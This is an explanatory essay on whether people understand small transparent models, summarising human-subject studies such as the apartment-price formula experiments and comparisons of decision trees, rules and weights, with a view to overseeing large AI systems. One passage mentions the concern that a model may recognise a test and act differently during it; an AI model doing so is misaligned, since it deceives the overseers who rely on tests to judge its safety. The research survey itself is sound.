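# Can people understand small models, and what does that mean for overseeing large ones?

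## What does it mean to understand a model, and how is that tested?

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to make models understandable to people. A model is a procedure that turns an input into an output, such as a patient's test results into a risk of death, or the first half of a sentence into a guess at the next word. A programmer chooses the procedure's general form, and a computer then adjusts its numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Some models have only three parameters, while the language models behind current chatbots have billions.

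Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argued in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that not every model needs explaining. People can do without an explanation of a system that sorts postal codes, for example, because they already trust it or its mistakes do little harm. Explanation becomes useful when nobody can fully state what the system ought to do, and they gave safety as one example. No one can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so a person has to check whether its reasoning is sound.

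### The basic kinds of model

The simplest kind is a linear formula, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A used-car dealer might have one like this (the numbers are invented):

price in dollars = 18,000 − 1,200 × age in years − 0.05 × miles driven

For a five-year-old car with 40,000 miles, the formula gives 18,000 − 6,000 − 2,000 = 10,000 dollars. A formula with forty inputs works the same way but takes longer. This is one reason many researchers favour sparse models, which use few inputs or have few nonzero weights.

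A decision tree uses a branching series of questions instead of a sum. For example, it might ask whether the car is more than six years old and, if so, whether it has gone more than 100,000 miles. Each path through the questions ends at a leaf, which holds a price. A rule list is a single sequence of if-then statements. The user reads down the list and takes the answer from the first statement that applies.

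A neural network consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit computes its own linear formula, applies a simple nonlinear function to the total (a common one turns every negative number into zero), and passes the result to the next layer. A network that predicted a car's price from its age and mileage using a single layer of ten units would have 41 parameters and need 30 multiplications per prediction.

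A model is transparent if the person using it can see all of its workings, and a black box if she can see only its inputs and outputs. The literature often uses these terms more loosely. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) applied the term "black box" to a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. Theirs had a hundred trees and seven inputs. Nothing in it was hidden, and they considered any single tree readable, but they thought it unfeasible for a person to understand how the hundred trees behave together.

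### Three senses of transparency

Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and distinguished three properties that the word "transparent" might refer to.

Simulatability, the strictest of the three, means that a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. The car formula passes easily. Decomposability means that every input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation, as when one branch of a medical decision tree picks out the patients with high blood pressure. Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For a linear formula, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even with data that nobody has seen yet. Lipton knew of no such guarantee for deep neural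 networks. He also wrote that human beings have none of these three properties.

He was wary of decomposability even in linear models. In a linear formula for flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the formula also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, presumably because the people most at risk are also the most likely to get vaccinated. A reader could therefore read a positive weight correctly and still wrongly conclude that vaccines cause flu.

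Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its kind. A full decision tree with twenty levels of questions takes only twenty steps to use, but it has about a million leaves, too many for anyone to hold in mind. Lipton therefore allowed for two versions of the property, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction. A linear formula with thousands of inputs does worse on both than the 41-parameter network above. Lipton concluded that no kind of model is interpretable by nature, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. However, a person could compute the small network's output by hand and still not know what its individual units represent.

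### Four tests of understanding

These definitions describe models but leave open what a person can do with one. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted experiments, because they thought too much of the field relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation. In the most demanding, experts do their actual job with the model's help, as when doctors diagnose patients. A less demanding version gives lay people a simplified task. The least demanding involves no people, only a stand-in measure such as sparsity. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this level most appropriate where earlier experiments on people had validated the stand-in.

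The people in such experiments can face at least four rather different tasks.

Forward simulation means predicting a model's output for a new input, even when that output is wrong. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, pointed out that people can score well on this test without understanding the model, because some explanations give the output away and because guessing the true answer works if the model is usually right. So they tested people on different cases from the ones explained to them, and balanced cases the model got right against cases it got wrong. They also tested everyone first without explanations, a control they found in no earlier study.

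Counterfactual simulation starts from a case whose output the person already knows. The experimenter changes something in the input, say by adding two years to a car's age, and the person predicts the model's new output. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's earlier proposal, the person works out what would have to change for the model to give a desired output. Hase and Bansal reversed the task because predictions are easier to collect in quantity.

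Error detection means noticing that an output is wrong and not following it. Skill at simulation is not enough for this. Lipton retells the case of a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because these patients had received more aggressive treatment, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken that treatment away. Someone who could reproduce every output of the model could still miss this problem, which a doctor might notice at once without ever having looked at the formula.

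The remaining task is to change the model, or its output, on purpose. Borrowers already change the output of credit-scoring models. The American company FICO trains its models by logistic regression, a close relative of the linear formula, and people can improve their scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. An engineer who wants to remove a fault from a model also needs to know which part to change and what else that change will affect.

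Success at one of these tasks may not carry over to the others. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people pictures of 24 plates of food, along with a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients and was wrong a quarter of the time. The AI explained its answers with a row of similar plates for half of the pictures and a list of the ingredients it had recognised for the other half. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers, and they got 64% right with either kind of explanation. In another, people gave their own answers while seeing the AI's recommendation. When that recommendation was wrong, the 65 people who saw explanations answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar plates but only 48% of the time with the ingredient lists, a difference that had not appeared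 in the prediction task. Different people did the two tasks, and the stakes were low, so the result does not show that skill at prediction is useless for catching errors. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

### Why the feeling of understanding is not a test

Asking people whether they understand a model is a much quicker test, but in the food experiment their answers would have been misleading. Most people (63%) preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and they trusted it more, although they more often missed its errors. They rated their understanding of the two AIs similarly. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that examining the lists took effort, which people avoided by accepting the AI's recommendation.

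Psychologists call the wider pattern the illusion of explanatory depth. People believe they understand bicycles or tides until someone asks them to explain, and then they rate their understanding lower. Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion with their random forest, which predicted whether borrowers on a fictional lending site would default. People without technical training saw sixteen loan requests, with shading to show how far each input had pushed the prediction up or down. The 40 participants in a supervised study and the 107 in an online one felt they understood the model less well after the researchers examined their understanding. This kind of shading doesn't show how the inputs interact, so a person can follow it for every loan and still misunderstand the model as a whole.

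Hase and Bansal, too, found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them. Researchers still measure how well people feel they understand. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that placing explanations written by a language model next to visualisations of an AI's decisions raised both perceived understanding and perceived trust. Such ratings are useful because people may ignore a tool they dislike, but the ratings are weak evidence that anyone would catch a mistake.

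### Tools for large models, and the people meant to use them

Nobody can step through billions of parameters, and *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody knows how to build a large language model that is readable by design, so explanation usually has to come after training. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of this work that explains a network's behaviour by its internal parts and how they interact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys what its tools produce. Some find features, which in a neural network are internal signals that track a property of the input, such as the presence of the colour blue. (In a model of car prices, "feature" usually means an input such as age.) Others find circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out one behaviour. In one small language model given the letters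 A B C A B, an early part marks each letter with the letter before it, and a later part uses those marks to find the letter that followed the earlier B, which leads the model to predict C. Other tools turn a network's internal activity into plain-language descriptions, sometimes written by a language model.

Much of this work has an overseer in mind, meaning a person responsible for judging whether an AI system is safe to use and for stepping in when it is not. She could simply test the system's behaviour, but Barez and colleagues warn that a model may learn to recognise a test and act differently during it. Hence the wish to look inside. Whether a circuit diagram is any help to her is then a question about her as well as about the diagram, and Barez and colleagues propose to measure it as a difference:

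explanation utility = P(correct prediction, with explanation) − P(correct prediction, without)

They add a matching score for errors fixed, and tasks in which people look for the cause of an error or propose a repair. They also concede that such studies are expensive, and that an explanation that is clear to interpretability specialists may be unclear to specialists in other fields.

Few researchers test explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had wording in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people. Suh and colleagues read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had carried one out. The figure is probably too low, because the search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" and would have missed an abstract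 that mentioned only "participants". Suh and colleagues respond that even a tenfold error would raise the share to just 7%. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to check 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and it found user studies in 11%. An earlier review of 300 papers, cited by Suh and colleagues, put the share at one in five. Roughly a tenth to a fifth therefore seems a fairer estimate for the main conferences than 0.7%.

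Some of the existing studies test very little. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues counted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable. Some work has a fair reason for going untested. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research on the insides of models if its main goal is scientific understanding, because it comes with no promise to users. That reason no longer applies when someone offers the same tools to an overseer.

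Small transparent models should be easy to understand. A person can see the whole of a short formula for the price of an apartment without a tool to extract it or a second model to describe it. If people still fail to predict such a model's output or catch its mistakes, it is unclear how much interpretability tools can help them understand large ones.

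## What happened when people were shown a price formula and asked to predict and correct it?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018; final version 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with the help of a linear formula that only some of them could see. The researchers pre-registered each experiment, filing their hypotheses before collecting any data so that they could not later present a chance pattern as one they had expected.

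### Five groups and one set of prices

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, all Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Four of the five groups also had a model. It used either two of these facts (bathrooms and square footage) or all eight, and its formula was either shown on the screen or hidden, with one group for each combination. The fifth group had no model.

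The four groups with a model saw the same predicted prices. To make the predictions match, the researchers gave both formulas the same constant and the same weights for bathrooms and square footage, and fit only the remaining six weights. They then rounded every prediction to the nearest $100,000 and picked ordinary apartments where the two rounded predictions agreed. Each formula explained 82% of the variation in prices. The groups therefore differed only in how the screen presented the model. If one model had been more accurate, people might have followed it more closely for that reason alone.

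Participants practised on ten apartments, seeing the model's price, giving their own estimate and then learning the real price. For each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for, without being shown the real price. The last two had odd layouts, and the model priced them far too high.

### The price of a third bathroom

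The two-input formula was this:

price in dollars = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

One of the ordinary apartments had one bedroom, one bathroom and 925 square feet. The formula gives a price of $350,000 + $925,000 − $260,000 = $1,015,000. The apartment had sold for $925,000, so the formula's price was $90,000 too high, which is a fairly typical error.

For an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, the formula predicts a price of 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = 1,516,000 dollars. This apartment is about a fifth smaller than the other one, but its predicted price is half a million dollars higher because the two extra bathrooms add $700,000. The formula cannot account for a one-bedroom apartment having little use for three bathrooms. The eight-input formula included bedrooms, but it also just added a separate amount for each input, and it predicted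 $1,475,960.

The researchers invented this apartment because they found no suitable one in their sales data. It therefore has no true price, though they were confident that $1.5 million was too much. The other odd apartment was real, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It sold for $649,000, but the two-input formula predicted $1,190,000. It was also the only apartment for which the two formulas' predictions differed, with the eight-input formula's prediction about $90,000 lower.

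Anyone who could see the formula had enough information to spot the problem. The researchers had noticed the formula's large weight on bathrooms and built the test around it. They suspected that seeing the formula would help participants catch the mistake too. But they pre-registered only the prediction that the groups would differ, because people who understand a model may also be more willing to go along with it.

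### Predicting the model and following it

The averages for the ten ordinary apartments, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report them, were as follows.

| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's price | Distance of own estimate from the model's price | Error in own estimate of the sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, formula visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, formula visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
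| Two inputs, formula hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, formula hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

Guessing the model's price tests forward simulation, and the short visible formula clearly helped. But even people who saw it were off by $132,000 on average, on apartments that sold for about $1.2 million. The calculation takes only two multiplications, an addition and a subtraction, and someone who did it correctly could have missed the displayed price by at most $50,000, because of rounding. So many people must have estimated by eye or made mistakes.

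The group that could see the eight-input formula was the worst at predicting its model's prices, even though it had more information about its model than the two groups with a hidden formula, who could only generalise from the prices they had already seen. The researchers had not pre-registered this comparison, but they found the same pattern in their second experiment.

Being able to predict the model did not lead people to follow it. They would have done better to follow it on these ten ordinary apartments, where the two-input formula's average error was about $178,000, well below that of any group. The researchers had expected people with the short visible formula to stay closer to the model than people with the hidden eight-input one. They found no significant difference, and the reported figures suggest that any benefit the experiment missed was probably below about $10,000. If anything,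 people who could see a formula of either length strayed slightly further from the model, by about $12,000. People with the short visible formula reported more confidence in the model's predictions than people with the hidden eight-input one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but that difference almost disappeared in the second experiment.

### Correcting the bad price

On the three-bathroom apartment, every group's average estimate was below the model's bad price of $1.5 million, so people did correct it to some extent. But those who could see a formula corrected it less. The reported statistics imply a small gap of about 0.19 standard deviations. If one person were drawn at random from those who saw a formula and one from those who did not, the person who saw the formula would be closer to the model's price about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

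New York prices are strange to most Americans, which might have confused participants. For the second experiment, the researchers therefore divided the prices by ten, to bring them near the national median, and repeated the procedure with 750 new people. The short visible formula was again the easiest to predict, with an average error of $12,000 compared with $20,000 to $26,000 in the other groups, but it again did not make people follow the model more closely. This time the researchers had pre-registered the prediction that a visible formula would make people worse at correcting the mistake, and it did, by about 0.34 standard deviations.

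Results for the real two-bathroom apartment were less clear. Showing people the formula did not significantly change how far they moved from the model's price in either experiment, but it made their estimates less accurate in both. People who had no model came closest to the true price. They had been the least accurate on ordinary apartments, by around $100,000, but they had not seen the model's inflated price for this one.

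These experiments count any large distance from the model's price as a correction, so a person could be counted as correcting the model without knowing what was wrong, or even after moving in the wrong direction.

### Estimating before seeing the model

The third experiment began as a check on the finding that people did not follow the visible formula more closely. Someone whose estimate ends up near the model's price may have moved there on its advice or may have thought so all along. Psychologists who study advice separate these cases with a measure called weight of advice:

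weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's price − first estimate|

If a participant first estimates $800,000, sees the model's prediction of $1,200,000, and settles on $1,100,000, she has moved $300,000 out of a possible $400,000, a weight of 0.75. The weight is 0 if she ignores the model and 1 if she adopts its price. It is undefined if her first estimate matches the model's.

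The measure requires a first estimate that the model has not influenced, which was harder to get than the researchers expected. In a pilot, people made a first estimate, saw the model and revised, one apartment at a time. Those with the short visible formula soon began making first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen. They had apparently learned the weights and were using them, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues consider a possible benefit of simple visible models. For the main experiment, 1,000 new people therefore estimated all twelve prices before hearing about a model, then went through the apartments again with its help.

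The average weight was 0.64 with either visible formula, 0.55 with the hidden two-input model and 0.60 with the hidden eight-input one. The pre-registered comparison, between the short visible formula and the hidden eight-input model, again showed no significant difference. When the researchers pooled the groups, however, they found that people gave more weight to the visible formulas than to the hidden models, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). In the first experiment, by contrast, people with a visible formula had strayed slightly further from the model's predictions. It would be hard to base a general rule about trust on two small effects in opposite directions. Another group saw the hidden eight-input model's predictions labeled "Human Expert" and gave them a weight of 0.61, practically the same as with the label "Model".

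Surprisingly, when the apartments were unusual, people who could see a formula corrected the model's price as much as people who could not.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just considered. In the first two experiments, people made their final estimate with their own guess of the model's price still on the screen. Those who saw the short formula tended to guess well, so when the model badly overpriced an apartment, the number on their screen was much too high. Those with a hidden formula wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the apartment's odd layout, and guessed lower. Being good at predicting the model may therefore have made people worse at correcting it. In the third experiment, the screen showed each person's own first estimate instead.

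The other reason is information overload. The researchers use this term to mean that a formula full of numbers draws attention away from the facts about the apartment, so people are less likely to notice that it has three bathrooms but only one bedroom. They do not mean that people run out of working memory. Someone who has already priced the apartment without a model has had a chance to notice the odd combination of rooms.

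Everyone in the third experiment estimated first, so it cannot show that estimating first removed the harm. It also omitted the task of guessing the model's price and had three practice apartments instead of ten.

### A warning about odd apartments

The fourth experiment tested the overload explanation more fairly. Its 800 new participants used only the two-input model, with the formula visible or hidden. None had to guess the model's price, so they had no such guess to anchor on. Half saw a red message beside each odd apartment, with a note that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and a request to take this into account. One odd apartment was the invented one from before. The other, also invented, had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, and the formula priced it at $1,140,000.

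| Average estimate | Formula visible, no warning | Formula hidden, no warning | Formula visible, warning | Formula hidden, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet (model: $1.5 million) | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet (model: $1.1 million) | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who saw the formula again stayed closer to the bad price, by about $110,000 per apartment, or a little over a third of a standard deviation. This time the researchers measured the direction of each correction as well as its size, so guesses above the model's price no longer counted in anyone's favour. Nobody had guessed the model's price beforehand, so anchoring on such a guess cannot fully explain the harm.

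With the warning, the gap disappeared for the larger apartment. For the smaller one, the gap shrank to about $50,000 and was no longer statistically significant, though the shrinkage could be due to chance. The warning helped both groups, but it helped people who could see the formula more than those who could not, as one would expect if the formula had been drawing attention away from the apartment.

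This result isn't quite proof of overload, because the message did more than direct people's attention to the layout. It also told them that the layout mattered and asked them to act on it. People who saw the formula may have noticed the bathrooms but assumed that a model with such an orderly calculation must be handling them properly. The message would then have worked by reducing their trust in the model. Recording where people looked, or asking them to think aloud, could distinguish these explanations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did neither, and they write that the harm was "seemingly" due to overload.

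The warning also does not seem to have brought people close to a sensible price. They still valued the 726-square-foot apartment at $1.27 million on average. The real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment, which was slightly larger, had sold for about half that.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that designers could ask people for their own estimate first, hide the formula until someone asks to see it, and train a second model to flag unusual cases. Flagging works only if a person or program can recognise the unusual cases. In the experiment, the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual and why the model would misprice them.

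### How much weight the experiments can bear

In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins complains that the field has hardly any pre-registration, too few participants per experiment and little public data. These four experiments do well on all three, and the data and code for every figure and test are in an online repository. The harm to error detection appeared in three of the four experiments, each with new participants, so I expect it would appear again in the same setting.

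The setting is narrow, though. Participants were lay people who spent one short session on the task for a flat fee of between $1.00 and $2.50, with no bonus for accuracy. An overseer would presumably try harder, and these results don't show whether specialists would do better. All four experiments used linear formulas for apartment prices. The evidence on mistakes comes from only three odd apartments, two of them invented, and all three involve the same large weight on bathrooms. A different flaw, such as a weight with the wrong sign, might be much easier to see in a formula than in a list of predictions.

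The comparison between two and eight inputs is also harder to interpret than the one between visible and hidden formulas. People with the two-input model knew six things about each apartment that the model didn't use, and some may have distrusted it because of that. The eight-input formula gave total rooms a negative weight to offset the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and a reader could easily mistake this weight for an error.

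### Later studies with other tasks

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time of day, with help from a model. The model has a separate curve for each input, and its prediction is the sum of the values on those curves. About half the participants saw the curves. They were slightly more willing to use the model and made slightly smaller errors, but neither difference was statistically significant. Letting people adjust the model's predictions did make them more willing to use it. The result for showing the curves agrees with the apartment experiments on whether people follow a visible model, but with about 140 people in each group, the study could easily have missed an effect of the size found there. It also didn't test unusual cases.

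*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a different problem, from a field study at a large fashion company. Employees accepted advice from an interpretable model less often than advice from an uninterpretable one. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers' explanation is that people who can see a model's workings may believe they understand them. So seeing how a model works may lead people to override good advice in one setting and accept a bad price in another. But the fashion company's two models may also have differed in other ways, so visibility may not explain the whole difference.

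The most encouraging result comes from a small pilot by Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* They deliberately trained a bike-rental model on too little data, so that it predicted, for example, more rentals in high winds. They showed 42 people the model's curves, told them it was imperfect, and let them practise with feedback on sixteen cases, half of which the model got badly wrong. On new cases, without feedback, the participants were off by 99 bikes on average and the model by 121. The participants also had a 33% success rate at identifying the regions where the model went wrong, compared with 17% for guessing.

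These people had advantages the apartment participants lacked. They spent 74 minutes on the study on average, could earn a bonus of up to £8, and knew from the start that they should look for faults. Everyone saw the curves, so the pilot can't show that the curves helped. Participants may not have needed them, since most people already know that strong wind discourages cycling.

*Comparables XAI*, a 2026 study of explanations that adjust the prices of similar houses, reports that some of the less technical participants struggled to grasp the linear factors. One of them checked only whether each adjustment went in a sensible direction and then accepted the resulting price. The bathroom formula would pass that check even though the amount is wrong, because an extra bathroom should raise the price of an apartment.

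## Do people predict rules, decision trees and point scores any better?

The apartment formulas required people to multiply and add. Decision trees and rules mostly require comparisons, and point scores only require adding small whole numbers, so people might predict these models more accurately.

Suppose a lender decides on loans with this small tree (the numbers are invented):

- Are the applicant's debts more than 40% of her income?
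  - No. Has she missed a payment in the past year?
    - No: approve.
    - Yes. Has she been in her job for more than two years?
      - Yes: approve.
      - No: refuse.
  - Yes. Is her income above $80,000?
    - No: refuse.
    - Yes. Has she missed a payment in the past year?
      - No: approve.
      - Yes: refuse.

A decision table presents the same model as a grid, with a column for each question and a row for each of the six paths. The reader looks for the row that fits instead of following branches. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared such tables with trees and rules for credit scoring. Inexperienced users preferred the tables and answered more accurately with them, so a model's layout can matter as well as its content.

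Banks often use scorecards, which give points for each condition an applicant meets. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) describes one that gives 5 points for using a lot of one's available credit, 3 for being new to employment and 1 for being young. It flags anyone with 6 or more points as a likely defaulter. A tally counts every condition equally, and here it flags anyone who meets at least two. The tally would flag a young applicant who has just started work but uses little of her credit, while the scorecard would give her 4 points and not flag her.

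### Following branches and doing sums

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) ran the largest direct comparison of trees with formulas in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had made a full effort. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network with layers of three units. The inputs had names like "a" and "b", so nobody could guess the answer from knowledge of the subject.

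Slack and colleagues showed people the tree as a flowchart and the other two models as worksheets with a blank for every product and sum. People first ran the model on one case. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer, without blanks to fill in. All answers were yes or no, so guessing would have been right half the time.

| Model | Right on the original case | Right after the change | Right on both |
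|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Trees did best on every measure, but these percentages include lucky guesses. If everyone on the original case either worked out the answer or guessed at random, a little over half worked it out for the tree, about 27% for the logistic regression and 20% for the network. That is a poor result for people who had a worksheet showing what to multiply. After the change, their answers for the network were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

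On the original case, the difference between the logistic regression and the network was small enough to be due to chance. Slack and colleagues suggest this was because the two worksheets looked so similar. If so, much of the difficulty came from the arithmetic, which even the supposedly interpretable formula required.

To measure difficulty in a way that would apply to any kind of model, they also counted the operations a computer performs to process a case. Each level of a tree takes three operations: reading an input, checking whether the path has ended, and making a comparison. An answer five levels down takes 17 operations in total, and one ten levels down takes 32. People took longer as the count rose for all three kinds of model. Their accuracy clearly fell with the count for trees but not for the other two kinds, perhaps because their counts varied less.

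People consistently failed on the largest networks, so Slack and colleagues suggested that people may struggle with any model of more than about 100 operations. But the study had no trees or formulas of that size, so the failures could be due to the number of operations or to something else about the networks.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the rules themselves. They wrote sets of rules by hand for recommending meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, again so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people and analysed 367. Most of the others had failed the practice questions. Participants used the rules to make a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a change in the alien's circumstances would affect whether a recommendation was right.

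Each new concept in the rules added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly. Lage and colleagues use "new concept" to mean a combination of conditions that the reader has to work out before applying a rule. For example, the lender might define "stretched" applicants as those with debts above 40% of income and earnings of $80,000 or less, and then write several rules about them. Each extra line added only about one second, and repeating the same condition in several rules had no significant effect.

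People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept was named and defined on its own line than when the rules spelled out its conditions each time, although a programmer would probably expect the name to help. Lage and colleagues suggest that the separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan.

None of these kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues asked people to put accuracy before speed, and they think this is why the harder rules slowed people down instead of making them less accurate. But they also excluded anyone who couldn't do the practice questions. Slack and colleagues didn't, which may be one reason they saw accuracy fall as trees got deeper.

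People did answer fewer questions correctly when they had to consider a change than when they had to make a recommendation from the same sort of rules, and they took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer. The longest set had only ten rules, so these results don't show that length is harmless in general, but they suggest that line count is a poor measure of how hard a model is to read. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* similarly warns that equating comprehensibility with small size can lead to models that are neither accurate nor comprehensible.

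### Simple models as explanations of a neural network

People also use simple models to explain complex ones. A researcher fits a short formula or a small tree to a neural network's outputs, and the reader uses it to predict what the network will output. If a prediction is wrong, the reader may have made a mistake, or the simple model may match the network poorly.

Hase and Bansal tested explanations of this kind in 2020 on 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, collecting 2,166 predictions. One network judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared five kinds of explanation:

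- LIME, a list of weights that approximates the network near a single case.
- Anchor, a rule that almost guarantees the same output wherever it applies.
- A series of small changes to the case that ends by flipping the output.
- A prototype, meaning a similar case that the model already knows.
- A combination of all four.

Before seeing explanations, the students predicted 63% of outputs correctly for the reviews and 71% for the income records. LIME raised their accuracy on the income records by 11 percentage points. When Hase and Bansal pooled the two kinds of data, prototypes raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on questions about altered inputs. No method clearly helped with the reviews, and the combination did not clearly help with either kind of data.

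This is only weak evidence that weights work better than rules. Anchor's rules raised accuracy on the income records by 5 points, less than half as much as LIME's weights did, but each figure has a margin of error of about 9 points. Hase and Bansal also made twenty comparisons in their two main analyses, so about one would probably have looked significant even if no explanation worked.

A rule for a single case can fail to cover a similar one. The network had rated one review positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that output. The students then had to predict the output for a version with "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and two other words changed. Anchor's rule no longer applied, so it didn't favor either answer. LIME did not help either, because it had given tiny weights to all three of the replaced words. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions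 were correct.

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Rules or Weights?*. It had 340 participants, not counting another 300 people who failed a comprehension check. A neural network classified wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility, using six properties of each. Participants saw a tree with two or three levels, a list of three or six weights, or sometimes one and sometimes the other. Each participant predicted 40 of the network's outputs, with the explanation visible for some and hidden for others, and was told the network's answer each time. The explanations matched the network on 90% of these cases, so someone who followed them perfectly would have scored about 90%.

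When people could see the tree, they predicted 79% of outputs correctly for mushrooms and 75% for wine. When they had to remember it, they got only 64% right for either. People who had learned weights did about equally well whether or not they could see them. On wine, those who had to remember the weights predicted 72% of outputs correctly, better than those who had to remember the tree. On mushrooms, people who could see the weights got only 66% right, compared with 79% for those who could see the tree. Bin Rawshan and colleagues think people did better with the tree on mushrooms partly because that data had more nonlinear relationships. Using six weights instead of three, or three tree levels instead of two, made no significant difference.

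The participants then had to flip the network's answer by changing one property of each wine or mushroom. For wine, 44% of attempts succeeded with weights and 27% with trees, while for mushrooms the kind of explanation made no significant difference. The much higher figures in the table above come from Slack and colleagues' yes-or-no question, which people could get right half the time by guessing.

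Some participants may have failed even though they read the explanation correctly. For example, a tree might have a threshold of 11% alcohol when the network only changes its answer at 12%, so moving the alcohol just past 11% would not change the network's answer. In simulations of these participants, larger changes succeeded more often. Bin Rawshan and colleagues take this as a sign that the boundaries in the explanations were substantially different from the network's.

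### Which way an input pushes, and what the model will do

Before the main study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud while using the explanations. Some multiplied each property by its weight, at least roughly. Others avoided the arithmetic by remembering that alcohol counted towards one answer and a vinegary taste towards the other, and judging by which properties looked high.

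Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of such readers, with a limited memory and a tendency to choose time-saving strategies. In the prediction task, its average accuracy was within about two percentage points of people's. Simulated readers who relied on direction and a rough sense of strength got 73% right on wine, compared with 48% for those who tried approximate arithmetic. On mushrooms, where the numbers were smaller and easier to handle, arithmetic worked better, with 63% right compared with 53%.

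The lender's tree shows why direction is so much easier. One applicant earns $90,000, has debts equal to 45% of her income, has missed a payment and has been in her job for five years. Most people would know without looking at the tree that the missed payment counts against her.

Predicting the decision takes three comparisons in the right order. The applicant's debts are above 40% of her income, her income is above $80,000, and she has missed a payment, so the tree's decision is to refuse her. Her five years in the job don't affect the result. A reader who knew only whether each factor helps or hurts would count her income and job in her favour and her debts and missed payment against her, and couldn't predict the decision.

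What-if questions are even harder. If this applicant's debts fell to 35% of her income, the tree would move on to a test of her job and approve her. If she had not missed a payment, the same fall in debt would make no difference, because the tree would approve her either way. So a reader who knows that lower debt never hurts an applicant may still be unable to tell whether it would help this one.

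A reader who knows only which direction each answer pushes the decision can predict most of the tree's decisions. The four questions divide applicants into sixteen types. Suppose the reader approves anyone with three or four favourable answers and refuses anyone with one or none. This agrees with the tree for all ten of those types. The other six types have two answers each way, and the tree approves three of them and refuses three. By guessing on those six, the reader would be right about 81% of the time overall if all sixteen types were equally common. On a test of only those six, the same reader would score 50%.

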